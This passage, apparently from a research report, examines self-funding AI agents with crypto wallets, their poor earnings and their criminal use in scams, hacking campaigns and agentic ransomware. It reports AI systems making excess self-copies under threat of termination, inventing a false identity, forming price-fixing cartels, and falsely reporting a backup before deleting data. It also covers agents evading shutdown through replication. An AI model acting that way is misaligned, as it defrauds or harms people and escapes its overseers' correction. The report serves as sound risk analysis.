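The loss was smaller than the tokens' quoted value, because the recipient could hardly have sold all of them at that price in such a small market. He sold a portion for about $40,000. The publicity also increased trading, which brought the agent more fees. Pash reports that the wallet held over $300,000 by the end of that day, several times what he had put in. An accident this profitable warrants a little suspicion, although his technical explanation is detailed and plausible.

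Afterwards the agent paid strangers $500 each for odd tasks, such as sitting at the Lincoln Memorial for half an hour without a phone. It disqualified three people who faked their submissions. This is quite good evidence that an agent with a wallet can get people to do things in the physical world, at least when the tasks are pleasant and well paid.

### Automaton, which has to pay to keep running

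All these agents could keep running after they ran out of money, as long as somebody else paid for their models. In February 2026 Sigil Wen, an American programmer, released Conway Research's *Automaton*, free software for agents that are supposed to pay their own costs. When a person first starts one, the program creates an Ethereum wallet and uses it to sign up for a server account, so the agent needs no account in a human's name. The person supplies a name and a "genesis prompt", the initial instruction. The agent then runs in a loop and can edit its own code, install tools, register web addresses and spend money.

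Its behaviour depends on its balance. It uses a leading model when it has plenty of credit. As the credit runs down, it switches to a cheaper model, drops nonessential tasks and looks for any source of revenue. It stops when the credit runs out. A successful agent can rent another server, put money in a new wallet, write a new genesis prompt and start a copy, which then has to support itself.

Wen also gave every agent a "constitution" of three laws, which it passes on to its copies. The first forbids harming people, deceiving them or breaking into systems, and takes priority over the agent's survival. The second requires the agent to earn its living through honest work, and the third forbids it to deny what it is. The agent cannot edit the file containing the laws, and its creator can inspect a record of every change it makes to itself.

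These limits differ in strength. The agent stops when its balance reaches zero because the server company will no longer serve it, but the law against spam works only if the model recognises spam and complies. The laws also bind only the agent, so a person who dislikes the constitution can delete it from their copy of the code. Wen published the code under a licence that lets anyone alter it, and other people have already made copies.

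The rule about money limits growth more than the talk of replication suggests. Suppose an agent has $60, earns $1 a day and costs $3 a day to run. It will last 30 days. If it gives half its money to a copy that earns and spends the same, each will last 15 days, so their combined running time is still 30 days. Copying increases the total running time only if the copies earn more than they cost or somebody tops up their wallets.

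In the first weeks, Wen paid most of the automatons' server bills himself. TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026) summarises an interview in which he said that thousands of automatons were running, that they used up server credits within minutes of his loading $1,000 at a time, and that he had maxed out his credit cards. He was vague about which of them made money, and said that successful agents would want to keep their methods secret. That may be true, but he might also have been vague because few of them earned anything.

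Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, publicly objected to the project that month. He argued against putting more distance between what AI systems do and the human feedback that could correct them. He said that doing so currently produces a lot of worthless output, and that with much more powerful AI it could cause an irreversible disaster for humanity. He also rejected the claim that the agents were sovereign, because they relied on models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

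The last point is correct. Automaton's documentation lists four models that agents can use, and three of them (Claude, GPT and Gemini) are available only through their developers or services the developers permit. Wen defends the project by arguing that people should build such agents in the open, where others can watch how they develop. This doesn't answer the objection about feedback, because people can watch an agent without being able to correct it.

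Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, could object to Automaton's agents but had no power to keep them off Base, the network built on top of Ethereum where they register their identities. The case resembles the unilateralist's curse, in that one optimistic programmer was enough to get the agents running, even though a well-informed and influential critic opposed them.

### Billions in tokens, cents in payments

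Marino and Juels report that tokens related to AI agents had a combined market value of more than $70 billion at their peak, around the beginning of 2025. Market value is the latest price multiplied by the number of tokens, so it is far more than traders paid in, and it can disappear quickly. By mid-February 2025, according to onchainlu, the Virtuals platform's token had fallen about 78% from its high, and the token of AI16Z, a fund supposedly run by an AI agent, had fallen about 93%. Freysa's token had fallen 64%. AIXBT's token dropped a further 21% on the day of the theft, to around 9 cents.

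Actual purchases by agents are tiny in comparison. The main standard for them is x402, named after "402 Payment Required", a web error code reserved decades ago but hardly used. A website answers an agent's request with a price. The agent's wallet signs a payment, usually in a stablecoin (a token designed to stay worth one dollar), and the website delivers the data or service. When Coinbase launched its agent wallets, it claimed more than 50 million x402 transactions, according to PYMNTS's *Coinbase Debuts Crypto Wallet Infrastructure for AI Agents*.

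On Solana, BlockEden.xyz counted over 35 million transactions worth just over $10 million, an average of about 29 cents. At that average, its weekly rate of 500,000 transactions would come to roughly $145,000, less than a typical American supermarket takes in a week. The x402 standard is meant for small payments, so the low average isn't a sign of failure. But the totals are an upper limit on real commerce by agents, because they include developers' tests and payments between wallets with the same owner, and fees are so low that inflating the count would cost very little. An x402 payment also need not come from an unscoped agent. It could come from a company's research assistant buying one article for 20 cents.

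Estimates of how many agents use blockchains deserve similar caution. Marino and Juels cite an estimate of up to a million. They also cite a prediction of a trillion by 2040 from the chief executive of Tether, which issues the largest stablecoin and would profit from that growth.

### What a wallet adds to the danger

Agents can also pay through ordinary banks and card networks, so Marino and Juels, who first made their argument in 2025, focus on what is different about crypto. In their hypothetical example, a deployer tells an agent to increase its holdings, and the agent does so by launching a pyramid scheme as a smart contract.

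A bank could freeze the scheme's account and perhaps return the money. On a blockchain, nobody may be able to stop the contract or reverse the payments, and it could keep attracting victims long after the agent has stopped running. Marino and Juels call this harm "autonomy". They use "anonymity" for the difficulty of tracing the scheme to a particular agent, or even of telling that an agent and not a person was behind it. Investigators who can't identify the agent can't shut it down before it starts another scheme. "Automaticity" refers to the way smart contracts help an agent find accomplices. A contract can promise to pay whoever meets its conditions, so a criminal supplier doesn't have to trust the agent or know what it is. An honest company that sells computing power might also not know that its customer is an AI agent.

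An agent might not need its deployer to provide a wallet, because a model that can write software can create its own keys. The evaluation organisation METR has included setting up a Bitcoin wallet in its tests of whether a model could replicate itself.

The record so far supports part of this. The payments from Freysa, AIXBT and Lobstar Wilde were all mistakes or thefts, and in each case the money was gone once the wallet had signed. Lobstar Wilde and Luna have both paid strangers to do things, though the tasks were harmless. There is almost no evidence about anonymity, and there couldn't be much. These agents are known because they sought publicity, and an agent that quietly traded for an anonymous owner would look like any other trader.

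Marino and Juels acknowledge several counterarguments. Blockchains are public, which sometimes helps investigators, and people usually have to go through an exchange to turn crypto into ordinary money. Some contracts can be cancelled, and stablecoin issuers can freeze funds. Marino and Juels want researchers to develop safeguards, including tests before an agent gets access to a wallet, spending limits, a second signature for payments and off-switches for contracts that agents create. Most of these have to be in place before the agent has the money. A careful company will use them, but Pash, who builds agents professionally and understood the risks, let his agent spend without an effective limit because that was the fun of it.

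### Paying for an agent or for a story

The fall in GOAT's price in October 2024 was close to an experiment on what buyers of these tokens want, and it suggests that they put a high price on the bot's apparent independence. Truth Terminal made a spelling mistake, and traders concluded that a human was writing the posts. BeInCrypto reported that the token lost half its value in a day, then partly recovered after Ayrey explained that language models make such mistakes too. The token itself had not changed, and it gave its owners no claim on anything the bot did.

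Ayrey had never hidden that he filtered the posts and held the wallet, yet traders still bought GOAT at a higher price than before the scare. They seem to have cared much more about whether a machine wrote the jokes than whether it controlled the money. The newsletter amistrongeryet relayed a report that people kept sending Truth Terminal new tokens in the hope that it would promote them, as they might with a celebrity who has a large following.

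Freysa is the best counterexample, because its makers worked hard to prove that no single person controlled the keys, and that proof was part of its appeal. Even so, its token had a market value of about $221 million in February 2025, when its games had paid out just over $103,000 in total and the project had barely explained what the token was for. Lobstar Wilde did control its money, but its token rose by nearly 190% after the agent gave away its holdings by mistake, so buyers were evidently not paying for competence.

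This evidence suggests that most of the money has gone to stories about autonomous agents. That weakens the claim that crypto will make unscoped agents common, because a person operating an agent from a control panel can offer the same story more cheaply and with less risk. Demand can also fall quickly, as it did during the losses of early 2025.

Speculation supports the claim that such agents will persist. Speculators' money can reach a real agent even if they don't want one, as the trading fees in Lobstar Wilde's wallet show. If that wallet's $300,000 could be turned into cash, and the agent cost $1,000 a month to run, one weekend's proceeds would have paid for 25 years of operation.

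## Whether unsupervised agents can pay for themselves

Lobstar Wilde got most of its money from speculators in a single weekend. Few agents are so lucky, and when an agent earns less than it costs, somebody has to pay the difference. If nearly all unscoped agents lose money, their number depends on how much their owners are willing to lose. The owners' willingness matters much less if agents can make a profit.

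### Subsidies, income and copies

Suppose that each agent costs c dollars a day to run and earns r dollars a day, with r below c. Its owner loses c − r every day. If all the owners together are willing to lose B dollars a day, the number of agents they can sustain is

n = B/(c − r)

If r is above c, an agent can save its profit and use it to start a copy. Say that a copy costs $60 to set up and that each agent makes a profit of $1 a day. An agent can then afford a copy after 60 days, and so can each of its copies, so the population doubles every 60 days at first. But copies of the same agent look for the same work. If customers spend M dollars a day in total and n agents share it equally, each agent earns M/n. Growth stops when competition has lowered this to c, at

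n = M/c

Owners who add a subsidy raise the limit to (M + B)/c. Subsidy pays for running time just as revenue does, so a small market can support a large population if the subsidy is large enough. These formulas treat all agents as alike, but in practice a few might make a profit while most lose money.

### Sami and the other OpenLife agents

In June 2026 an agent called Sami, which blogs as samiopenlife, published its accounts in *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*. On average, it spent $30 a day and earned 63 cents. Income covered about 2% of costs, which would have to fall about 47-fold for the agent to break even. A subsidy of $1 million a month, or about $33,300 a day, would sustain roughly 1,100 such agents, and nearly as many if they earned nothing.

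The cost figure is probably too high. It is exactly 79 times $30, but sami (2026) had already reported the same total on day 75, in *The Paper Got Rejected*, so it doesn't look metered. An earlier post by samiopenlife, *What $15 a Day Buys You*, put the daily cost at $15 and the total after 58 days at $870.

The researchers' own paper, *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026), fits the lower figure better. It describes six agents that started with a balance of $600, and each would stop when its money ran out. None earned enough to avoid this, so from 9 May the researchers kept them running with $15 a day, which they called a basic income. If Sami had spent $600 by then, its total spending by day 79 would be about $1,140. Its earnings would cover about 4% of that, and $1 million a month would sustain about 2,400 agents like it.

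The researchers subsidised all six agents, but one second-hand account, Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later*, reported that they walked away, that five agents ran out of money and shut down, and that Sami survived by working like a freelancer. It warned readers that its only source was a thread on X. According to samiopenlife's *What It's Like to Be Told Good News*, another of the agents, ne, was still sending email that summer, when it told Sami that a workshop had accepted their paper.

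The researchers created accounts, repaired failures and built things the agents asked for, though they mostly didn't direct the agents' daily activities. On day six, somebody told Sami it was being too complacent about earning nothing, and it began looking for paid programming jobs, as sami openlife recounts in *Day 6*. In late April, the team also removed a clause in OpenClaw's standard instructions that told the agent not to pursue self-preservation, replication or acquiring resources. After this and other changes, the agents did much more on their own initiative, but they still didn't earn enough to cover their running costs.

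Part of the problem was that Sami's heartbeat initially woke it every five minutes, so it spent most of its daily budget waking up and going back to sleep. Finding customers was harder to fix. Sami earned its $50 from a single contract, to build a bot, in its second week. One publishing site then banned its account, another suspended it, and a third limited how often it could post. It listed itself on one job market for agents but got no work there, and its bids for several jobs on another were all rejected. Masumori and colleagues conclude that a model that competently solves the problems it is given is much weaker at finding problems that would keep it running.

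In mid-June a stranger paid $5 for a collection of Sami's essays. The researchers count this as the first income any of their agents earned outside an assigned task, evidently excluding the $50. By 12 August the agent had sold 11 copies of its collections for $55, samiopenlife reported in *What It's Like When the Fourth Volume Sells*. That is about 93 cents a day, or 6% of its allowance. The agent could not set up the shop and the payments for the newest volume itself, so Masumori did.

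The buyers seem to have been more interested in Sami than in essays generally. *What It's Like When the Third One Sells* (samiopenlife, 2026) reports that one reader bought three of the first six copies. The agent's earlier news summaries each got zero to three views, while a piece about its own existence got 59.

### Other agents told to earn a living

The most careful measurement outside a research group comes from a programmer in Poland, who described it in a funding proposal on Manifund, a website where donors support projects. In August 2026 he gave an agent a server, a wallet with 21.5 USDC (a stablecoin) and the job of paying for itself. A month later the agent had earned $1.11, bringing the wallet to 22.61 USDC. He estimates that the server cost $10 a day. By those figures the server cost about 270 times what the agent earned, although he put it at 125 times in the proposal.

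Poor work does not explain the result. The agent made 50 submissions for bounties, which are rewards for completing a task. Nobody rejected any of them, and the agent came first twice, once against 128 competitors. All its income came from bounties that humans had posted.

On 21 August the programmer then went through the entire registry of services that accept x402, a standard for payments by software. The registry had 15,155 listings, which together took in about $32,000 over 30 days, with 68% going to one seller of gift cards. The median listing took in two cents a month. Another marketplace had 290 agents offering their services and had never recorded a contract. The programmer's own 12 small programs on a software marketplace had no users.

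M/c gives a rough ceiling on the number of agents this market could support. If all $32,000 went to agents that cost $300 a month each, it would support about 107 of them, or 34 without the gift cards. Many of the sellers are probably ordinary companies, which would make the true number lower. The registry may miss some payments, but it would have to miss nearly all of them for this market to support a large population of agents.

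Another agent found the same shortage of buyers. *12 Days as an Autonomous AI Agent* (kai-agent-free, 2026) describes an agent that ran on Claude, began with about $10 in cryptocurrency, and had to cover its own bills or eventually shut down. On one site, the few paid tasks offered $1 to $15, and each attracted from 50 to more than 180 proposals. On another, two jobs had 28 and 57 bids. The agent also built an email service for other agents but was its only user, and after 12 days it had earned nothing.

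An agent also called Kai, possibly the same one, cost less to run than Sami. *Agent Economics* (Kai, 2026) lists costs of about $85 a month, including $55 for the model, mostly to read files and check whether anything had changed. The agent's operator paid for the model. After 79 days, the agent had earned nearly 20,000 satoshis (0.0002 bitcoin), almost all of it in tips. That is $20 if a bitcoin is worth $100,000.

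More ambitious goals didn't help. The agent behind adamloveai (2026) came online in February with instructions to make $1 million by the end of the year. It created ten digital products and pitched the five biggest publishers, but had earned nothing by April. *I deployed an AI agent to chase a $5,000 bounty* also reports zero earnings. In *I'm an AI with $25 and a Mission*, Elif reports three failures in its first 48 hours, starting with a lending service that rejected its deposit.

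The clearest success is Earendel, an OpenClaw agent whose owner gave it $50 in February 2026 and told it to earn enough for a Mac mini. It made $880 in a week by writing and selling collections of prompts. The owner's account, *I gave my AI agent $50* (2026), explains that his Reddit post got more than 200,000 views. The 26 paying customers paid an average of $34 each for products with a minimum price of zero or $12, and he thinks they were "voting for the experiment". He also approved the agent's posts on X and got it past the tests that websites use to keep bots out.

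This kind of income probably can't support many agents. People will pay extra to help the first agent that tries to buy its own computer, but the thousandth is unlikely to get 200,000 views. The $880 also paid for a single purchase, so it doesn't show that the agent could cover its running costs every month. Qu and colleagues mention an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or about ten cents a post. That looks more like a business that others could copy, but the source is a LinkedIn post by the agent's builder that covers only one week.

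Owners also have more reason to advertise success than failure. If ten of 1,000 owners make a profit, and half of those ten write about it but only 2% of the others do, readers will find five successes and about 20 failures. They might conclude that one attempt in five works, when the real figure is one in a hundred. Some bias runs the other way, because an owner with a profitable method might keep it secret and "my agent earned $0" posts have become popular. Studies that count every case deserve the most weight, and their results are discouraging. All six OpenLife agents failed to support themselves, and the typical x402 listing earned almost nothing.

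### Agents that run businesses

Agents do much better when somebody else gives them a business to run. Vending-Bench 2, a test by the company Andon Labs, has a model run a simulated vending machine for a year. The model orders stock, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it. The score is the average of five such runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, the simulated business charges the agent $100 per million output tokens. When that summary was written, Claude Sonnet 4.6 led with an average final balance of $7,204, and GLM-5.1, an open-weight model, reached $5,634. So models from early 2026 could already earn more than they cost, at least in a simulation that supplied a machine, a location and a steady flow of customers. Sami ran on the same Claude model and had none of these. This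 is fairly good evidence that finding demand is the difficult part, and that using an open-weight model would not be a great handicap.

Real shops are harder to run. Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease in San Francisco and the goal of making a profit. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff, but mishandled their schedules and placed large unnecessary orders. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. *When an AI Agent Opens a New Store* put the shop's revenue at only $2,000 that spring. One of the founders said that Luna could do each task individually but perhaps lacked "a strategic element".

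Andon Labs also runs a café in this way. Fortune (2026) describes a lead agent that makes the decisions and delegates purchasing, customer messages and logistics to other agents, while people do the physical work. Mona, another of the company's agents, has made 44,000 Swedish kronor in sales, or a little under $5,000, according to Distill Intelligence's *Andon Labs*. That figure doesn't subtract costs, and Mona lost money on one event in return for publicity. These businesses have a backer who can absorb losses for years, as many human start-ups do.

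Newer models don't always do better. Distill Intelligence reports that Claude Fable 5, a much later model than Sonnet 4.6, underperformed on Vending-Bench and formed price-fixing cartels in most runs.

In about September 2026 the blogger Paras Chopra tested a more extreme version of the problem, described in Inverted Passion's *Asking agents to make money to survive*. He told agents to make money "by any means necessary" and warned them that they would die if they ran out of tokens. Every $100 they earned would buy them another million tokens. A second model simulated the internet, so the agents could not affect real people.

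One agent started with 10,000 tokens and spent much of its effort on its token budget. It repeatedly reminded itself to stay within the law and ran out of things to try. The other had a million tokens and explored more. It submitted five small transcription jobs for a possible $10, and when a website asked for its real identity, it invented a name, an address and a date of birth. Neither earned anything. Both suspected early on that they were in a simulation, which may have affected their behavior. The model running the simulation also determined whether they were paid, so the test is better evidence of what agents will try than of what they could earn.

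### Four levels of independence

Qu and colleagues divide the path from ordinary agents to self-sovereign ones into four levels:

| Level | What the agent can do | What can still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks with a sponsor's accounts and money | The sponsor ends the process or withdraws the credentials |
| 2. Economically self-sustained | Control its own funds and earn at least what it costs | Its host shuts down the server |
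| 3. Persistent | Start copies on other servers and pass on its keys and memory | Takedowns that outpace new copies |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Also change its strategies, tools and code as conditions change | No single organisation can easily do so |

Real agents don't reach these levels in order. Sami rewrites the files that guide its behaviour, which belongs to level 4, but its money comes from a sponsor, as at level 1. Automaton's agents can start copies of themselves, which belongs to level 3, but their creator pays for the servers. Agents seem to get stuck at level 2. None of the agents in these trials has shown that it can cover its full costs for several months from work that people would buy even if they had never heard of the experiment.

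Qu and colleagues name four barriers, and the trials contain examples of each. The first is a lack of evidence that agents can support themselves financially. In some benchmarks, agents do work worth more than it costs them, but those tests give them one isolated task at a time. The second is that platforms try to keep bots out, as Sami found on two publishing sites. The third is that open environments expose agents to manipulation. Another OpenLife agent, liv, accepted an access key from an unsolicited email and ran a command with it before checking who had sent it. The fourth is the difficulty of adapting when prices, rules and opportunities change. kai-agent-free posted more than 25 comments in one day without getting any response, and only later questioned why it had continued.

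The paper also considers who would keep the profits. A deployer could share a wallet with all the copies, tax each copy's surplus, or let every copy keep its own money. Qu and colleagues expect the first two to appear earlier because they reward the deployer. A shared wallet also lets the deployer stop the agents by withdrawing the money. Agents that keep everything they earn will therefore probably come from people who don't want a profit, and those people are also the most likely to subsidise a loss.

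### Willingness to copy

An agent that could afford copies of itself would also have to make them. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models and found that more than half had a pronounced tendency to make too many copies under pressure. The researchers put each model in charge of an online service running on a group of connected test computers. In one setting the service had to respond quickly as demand rose and fell, and in the other the model faced a threat of termination. The researchers never told the model to copy itself, but it could add copies of the service, and they recorded whether it added more than the job required.

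In the setting with changing demand, Qwen-2.5-72B made too many copies in all ten trials, while Claude Sonnet 4 completed the task every time without making too many. Reasoning before acting reduced the excess in the two Qwen3 models compared. Forbidding the use of extra resources worked well on some models and hardly at all on others.

This is weaker evidence of a drive to reproduce than the finding suggests, because adding copies of a busy service is a normal part of running one, the models already had permission to do it, and the copies stayed on the test cluster. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, and each setting had only ten trials. The study does show that many models misjudged how many copies they needed. If an agent had to cover its own costs, two unnecessary copies would roughly triple them without bringing in more work.

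### Cheaper and more capable models

The cost of a given amount of work is falling quickly. In September 2026, Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind a popular tool for building websites, published results for 17 models on a set of programming tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 58 of 63 runs for $75. The previous leader, Claude Opus 5, had succeeded in the same number for $120. Closing the 47-fold gap in Sami's accounts would take about eight more price cuts of that size, or about six with its summer income and its $15 allowance. If income stayed the same, that might not take many years.

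But income probably wouldn't stay the same, because other agents would get cheaper too. In the simple model above, if c falls tenfold, the same total spending can support ten times as many agents, each earning a tenth as much. Customers could also go without these agents. Somebody who can get a job done for 50 cents with their own AI subscription has little reason to pay an unknown agent $5. An independent agent would need something its customers couldn't get from the model directly, such as an audience, a reputation or access to information.

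Falling prices would have a more certain effect on subsidised agents. If the cost of running an agent like Sami fell from $30 to $3 a day and it still earned 63 cents, $1 million a month would sustain about 14,000 agents instead of 1,100. More people could also afford to subsidise an agent. The niche could grow a good deal this way, but none of the agents would be self-funding and it would still depend entirely on its owners' generosity.

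More capable models could help an agent in ways that lower prices don't, particularly if they get better at identifying what people need and persuading them to pay for it. The OpenLife agents ran on models from early 2026, so their failure is limited evidence about the models on sale by the end of the year. In the more recent case in Poland, the agent's work was already good enough to win competitions. Unless better models also bring in new customers, agents will mostly compete harder for the same bounties.

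Ball expects much the same for honest work. In Hyperdimensional he predicts that self-sovereign agents will take jobs on freelance platforms, and that competition will push their pay down to a "subsistence" level. Agents at that level would no longer need a subsidy, but they would have no money left to fund copies of themselves, and a modest rise in server prices could shut them down. He thinks they would look for higher-margin work, which is sometimes criminal. Qu and colleagues likewise warn that an agent deployed for a harmless purpose might drift towards illegal work if it found that this paid better.

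Ball says he is uncertain how much crime to expect, because it depends on what laws and institutions reward. He opposes a complete ban on self-sovereign agents partly because agents that couldn't work legally would have only illegal ways to pay their bills. A shortage of honest customers could have the same effect. When Sami lost its sources of income, it kept writing essays, but it could afford to because the researchers were paying for its model.

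## Scammers and other criminal users

The agents that tried to make money legally mostly failed because they could not find customers. A scammer needs far fewer victims than a legal business needs customers, and can contact a million people and ignore everyone who deletes the message. Most of the harm from an agent's mistakes also falls on strangers. Criminals therefore have less reason to be cautious than other risk-tolerant buyers, at least about harming other people.

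### Twenty-eight sales from 350 million emails

Email spam is a well-measured example of a business that can survive even though almost every attempt fails. For *Spamalytics* (2008), Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues infiltrated Storm, a botnet of hijacked computers, and changed the links in some of the spam it was already sending. The new links led to harmless copies of the spammers' websites, so the researchers could count would-be buyers without taking their money.

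Over 26 days, researchers tracked almost 350 million emails advertising an online pharmacy. Twenty-eight people tried to buy something, or one for every 12.5 million messages. All but one wanted a "male-enhancement" product, and the attempted orders totaled $2,731.88.

A campaign like this makes a profit if

q × v > c

where q is the chance that a message leads to a sale, v is what the spammer keeps from each sale, and c is the cost of sending one message. Here q was 0.00000008. The average order was close to $100, and Kanich and colleagues assumed that the spammer kept half, so q × v comes to about $4 per million messages. Hiring a botnet cost nearly $80 per million at the time, and anyone who did so would have lost about 95% of the money. The campaign made sense only if the spammers owned the botnet, in which case other people's computers did the sending for almost nothing. By post, at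 25 cents a letter, a single sale at that success rate would have cost over $3 million.

The researchers handled only about 1.5% of Storm's traffic. Scaled up, their figures imply sales of about $7,000 a day, and $3.5 million a year if the campaign never paused. That is a decent income for a small gang, but far less than the "millions and millions of dollars every day" that a security expert at IBM had described. Kanich and colleagues warn against applying their success rate to other campaigns. They also suspected that profit margins were thin enough for new defences to hurt the business, which also needed banks to process its customers' card payments.

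A scammer with an AI agent faces the same inequality with different numbers. A model's reply costs far more than an email, so nobody could afford to send 350 million replies to make 28 sales. But an agent can hold a conversation, which should raise the chance of success and the amount each victim pays. Suppose a whole conversation costs 20 cents and a successful scam brings in $500. The scam is then profitable if more than one person in 2,500 falls for it.

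### Criminal use by late 2026

Criminals were using AI well before 2026. Anthropic (2025) described a romance-scam bot and an AI-powered shop for stolen payment cards. HSToday's *Report Details How Cybercriminals Are Exploiting AI for Extortion, Fraud, and Ransomware* summarises a case in which criminals used Claude Code to extort at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services.

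Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, found that AI-powered scams took 4.5 times as much money per case as conventional ones and had nine times the transaction activity, according to BeInCrypto's *AI Is 2x Better at Exploiting Smart Contract Flaws Than Catching Them*. If both figures describe the same scams, the average payment was about half as large, which would fit scammers handling many more victims at once. Benzinga's *Artificial Intelligence Threat To Crypto Underestimated, Says This Influential Analyst* describes the scams as 4.5 times more profitable, but the figure measures the money taken in, before expenses. The comparison can't show that AI caused the difference, because the largest gangs may have adopted it first.

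The most detailed account of what criminals do with agents is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the hacking cases, models carried out or coordinated parts of the attack instead of only answering questions. Anthropic had described this approach in November 2025, in a campaign by a suspected state-sponsored group. By September 2026 it had found the approach among every class of attacker it investigated, partly because anyone can download software that does much of the coordination.

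Anthropic picked these cases because they were notable, and says they are not typical of misuse. It also sees only how people use its own models, so it would miss a gang running an open-weight model on its own computers. The cases are therefore good evidence of what criminals can do with agents, but they don't reliably show how many criminals use them that way.

Content that is easy to produce doesn't guarantee results either. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, and most of those Anthropic identified attracted little attention from real readers.

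### Who did what in three campaigns

A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages for the apps to at least 25,000 real people. It posed as more than 4,700 invented people. Matching that output would take about 350 people, each typing a message a minute for eight hours a day over the same two weeks.

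No one approved the model's messages in these conversations, but the studio had instructed it never to admit that it was automated, to deflect requests for video calls and to move through a fixed series of stages. About one profile in four belonged to a real gig worker, who could make video calls and so persuade users that the app was genuine. Users paid for additional messages, but Anthropic does not say how many of the 25,000 people the operation reached did so.

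In a second campaign, in spring 2026, a single French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media, think tanks and the companies that supplied their software. The activist chose the targets and decided what to do with the stolen data, while AI agents looked for weaknesses, reviewed code and checked one another's findings. The activist tracked 42 organisations and got into at least 14, a high success rate for one person, then published a dark web service that let users search by name for people affiliated with a political movement. The harm to people who had only joined a party or a mailing list could last for years.

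The third attacker was a Russian-speaking criminal who had earlier demanded between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for data from one victim. After breaking into one AI company, the attacker went after roughly thirty more in about four days. The attacker kept a file for each target that defined the scope of the work, and agents worked on it in parallel. One part of the system tested and attacked live websites without human supervision. The attacker stole access keys, but the stated goal was to reach an unreleased Claude model. More than a dozen approaches to reaching it failed.

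### Tolerating harm and giving up control

None of these operators seems to have wanted an agent that chose its own purpose. This is easy to miss because criminals who don't care about their victims seem not to care about risk in general.

In Grace's argument, buyers hold back because of the damage an agent does to its own deployer, and that damage may be larger for a criminal than for an honest hobbyist. An agent that steals money might send it to the wrong wallet, as Lobstar Wilde did with its tokens. It might also leave evidence of who started it, or attack a target that brings in the police. A thief whose agent loses the stolen money can't ask a court to get it back. A thief therefore needs an agent that hands over the money without exposing him, which is a fairly demanding standard of obedience.

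The dating apps show that a studio can accept a great deal of harm to its users while leaving the model very little freedom. In a few of the conversations that Anthropic sampled, users disclosed serious illness or acute distress. The model identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character, as its instructions required.

Anthropic found the same division of labour in the hacking cases. People stayed heavily involved in choosing targets, making money from the results and reviewing what the agents had found. The jobs that ran with no human involvement were narrow and repetitive. One Chinese-speaking group had thirteen agents that downloaded material from websites on a schedule. A Russian espionage operation used scheduled jobs to keep its access to stolen accounts and copy their files. These jobs may have had no end date, but their goals were no more open-ended than those of a backup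 program.

Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment not to publish it, gave their agents more freedom. An operator set a general goal, such as retrieving data from a set of companies, and the agent worked out how to do it and kept trying until it finished. Often the operator did not understand the victim's systems. One affiliate used agents for nearly all the work of stealing data that belonged to roughly 200 customers of a software company. These agents had wide permissions and needed little approval, as an unscoped agent does, but the operator still chose the job, and it ended once they had the data.

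More autonomous operations also did not reliably do more damage. Several of the worst break-ins in Anthropic's account came from operations that a person directed at every step. According to Anthropic, autonomy makes an operation faster, larger and cheaper, but the severity of the operation depends on many other things.

Some criminals probably don't share the thief's preference for control. Someone who wants to destroy things needs nothing back from the agent, and so loses less if it does something unexpected. A criminal might also hope that an agent acting alone would make the crime harder to trace. Both motives are plausible, but none of the cases involves a criminal who gave an agent its own wallet and let it decide how to make money. Such an agent would be notable enough that Anthropic would probably have described it if it had found one on its models, but one running on another developer's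 models could easily have gone unnoticed.

### JadePuffer and the missing key

The closest thing to an unsupervised criminal agent appeared in June 2026. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes an extortion attack that Clark's employer, the security company Sysdig, attributes to an AI agent. The agent encrypted 1,342 of the victim's configuration records, deleted the originals along with entire databases, and left a ransom note. It ran more than 600 separate pieces of code in quick succession. When one login failed, it found the cause and wrote a correct fix in 31 seconds, much faster than a person could have.

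But the agent may have ruined the extortion. It displayed the decryption key once and never saved it or sent it to anyone, so the victim could not have recovered the records by paying. The payment address in the ransom note appears as an example in Bitcoin's documentation, and the model may have repeated it from its training data. Clark can't rule out that the operator supplied the address, because it also belongs to a working wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin. If the address did come from the model, any ransom would have gone to a stranger. The agent also wrote that it had backed up the data before deleting it, but Clark found no evidence of a backup.

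An honest business would dismiss whoever lost its customers' data this way. A competent criminal would presumably object almost as strongly, because extortion depends on victims believing that payment will help.

There is some dispute about how independent the agent was. Clark calls the attack the first documented case of ransomware that a model ran from start to finish. But he explains in CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware* that a person set up the operation, provided the servers and chose the victim. The agent also used a database password it had not found during the attack, so somebody had probably obtained it earlier. Scholes (2026), in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, reports that Aaron Walton, of the security company Expel, thinks a human operator was still directing the model and looked distinctly unskilled.

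Both descriptions can be right. A person gave the agent a target and a job, then seems to have let it make the decisions during the attack. The agent had a specific task, so it wasn't unscoped, but its operator had clearly lost control of something important.

Walton's remark suggests how criminals could end up with badly controlled agents without wanting them. A skilled extortionist would have checked that the key was safe, but someone who couldn't have carried out the attack alone may not know what to check. As models improve, more people without the relevant skills will be able to attempt crimes like this, and many of them will be poor supervisors. The failure may not have discouraged this attacker. Clark had seen no other victims by July, but Callahan (2026) reports in *The Ransomware That Runs Itself* that the attacker later used a second kind of ransomware in the same environment.

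Stolen access makes such failures even cheaper. The activist's campaign ran for a month on other people's keys to AI models, and a ShinyHunters affiliate used one victim's key for about three weeks. A hobbyist has to pay the bills for an agent that earns nothing, but a criminal can pass them to a company that doesn't know about the agent, and so can keep it running through many failures. This lasts only until the company notices the charges or cancels the key, after which the criminal has to steal another.

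### When a criminal should keep watch

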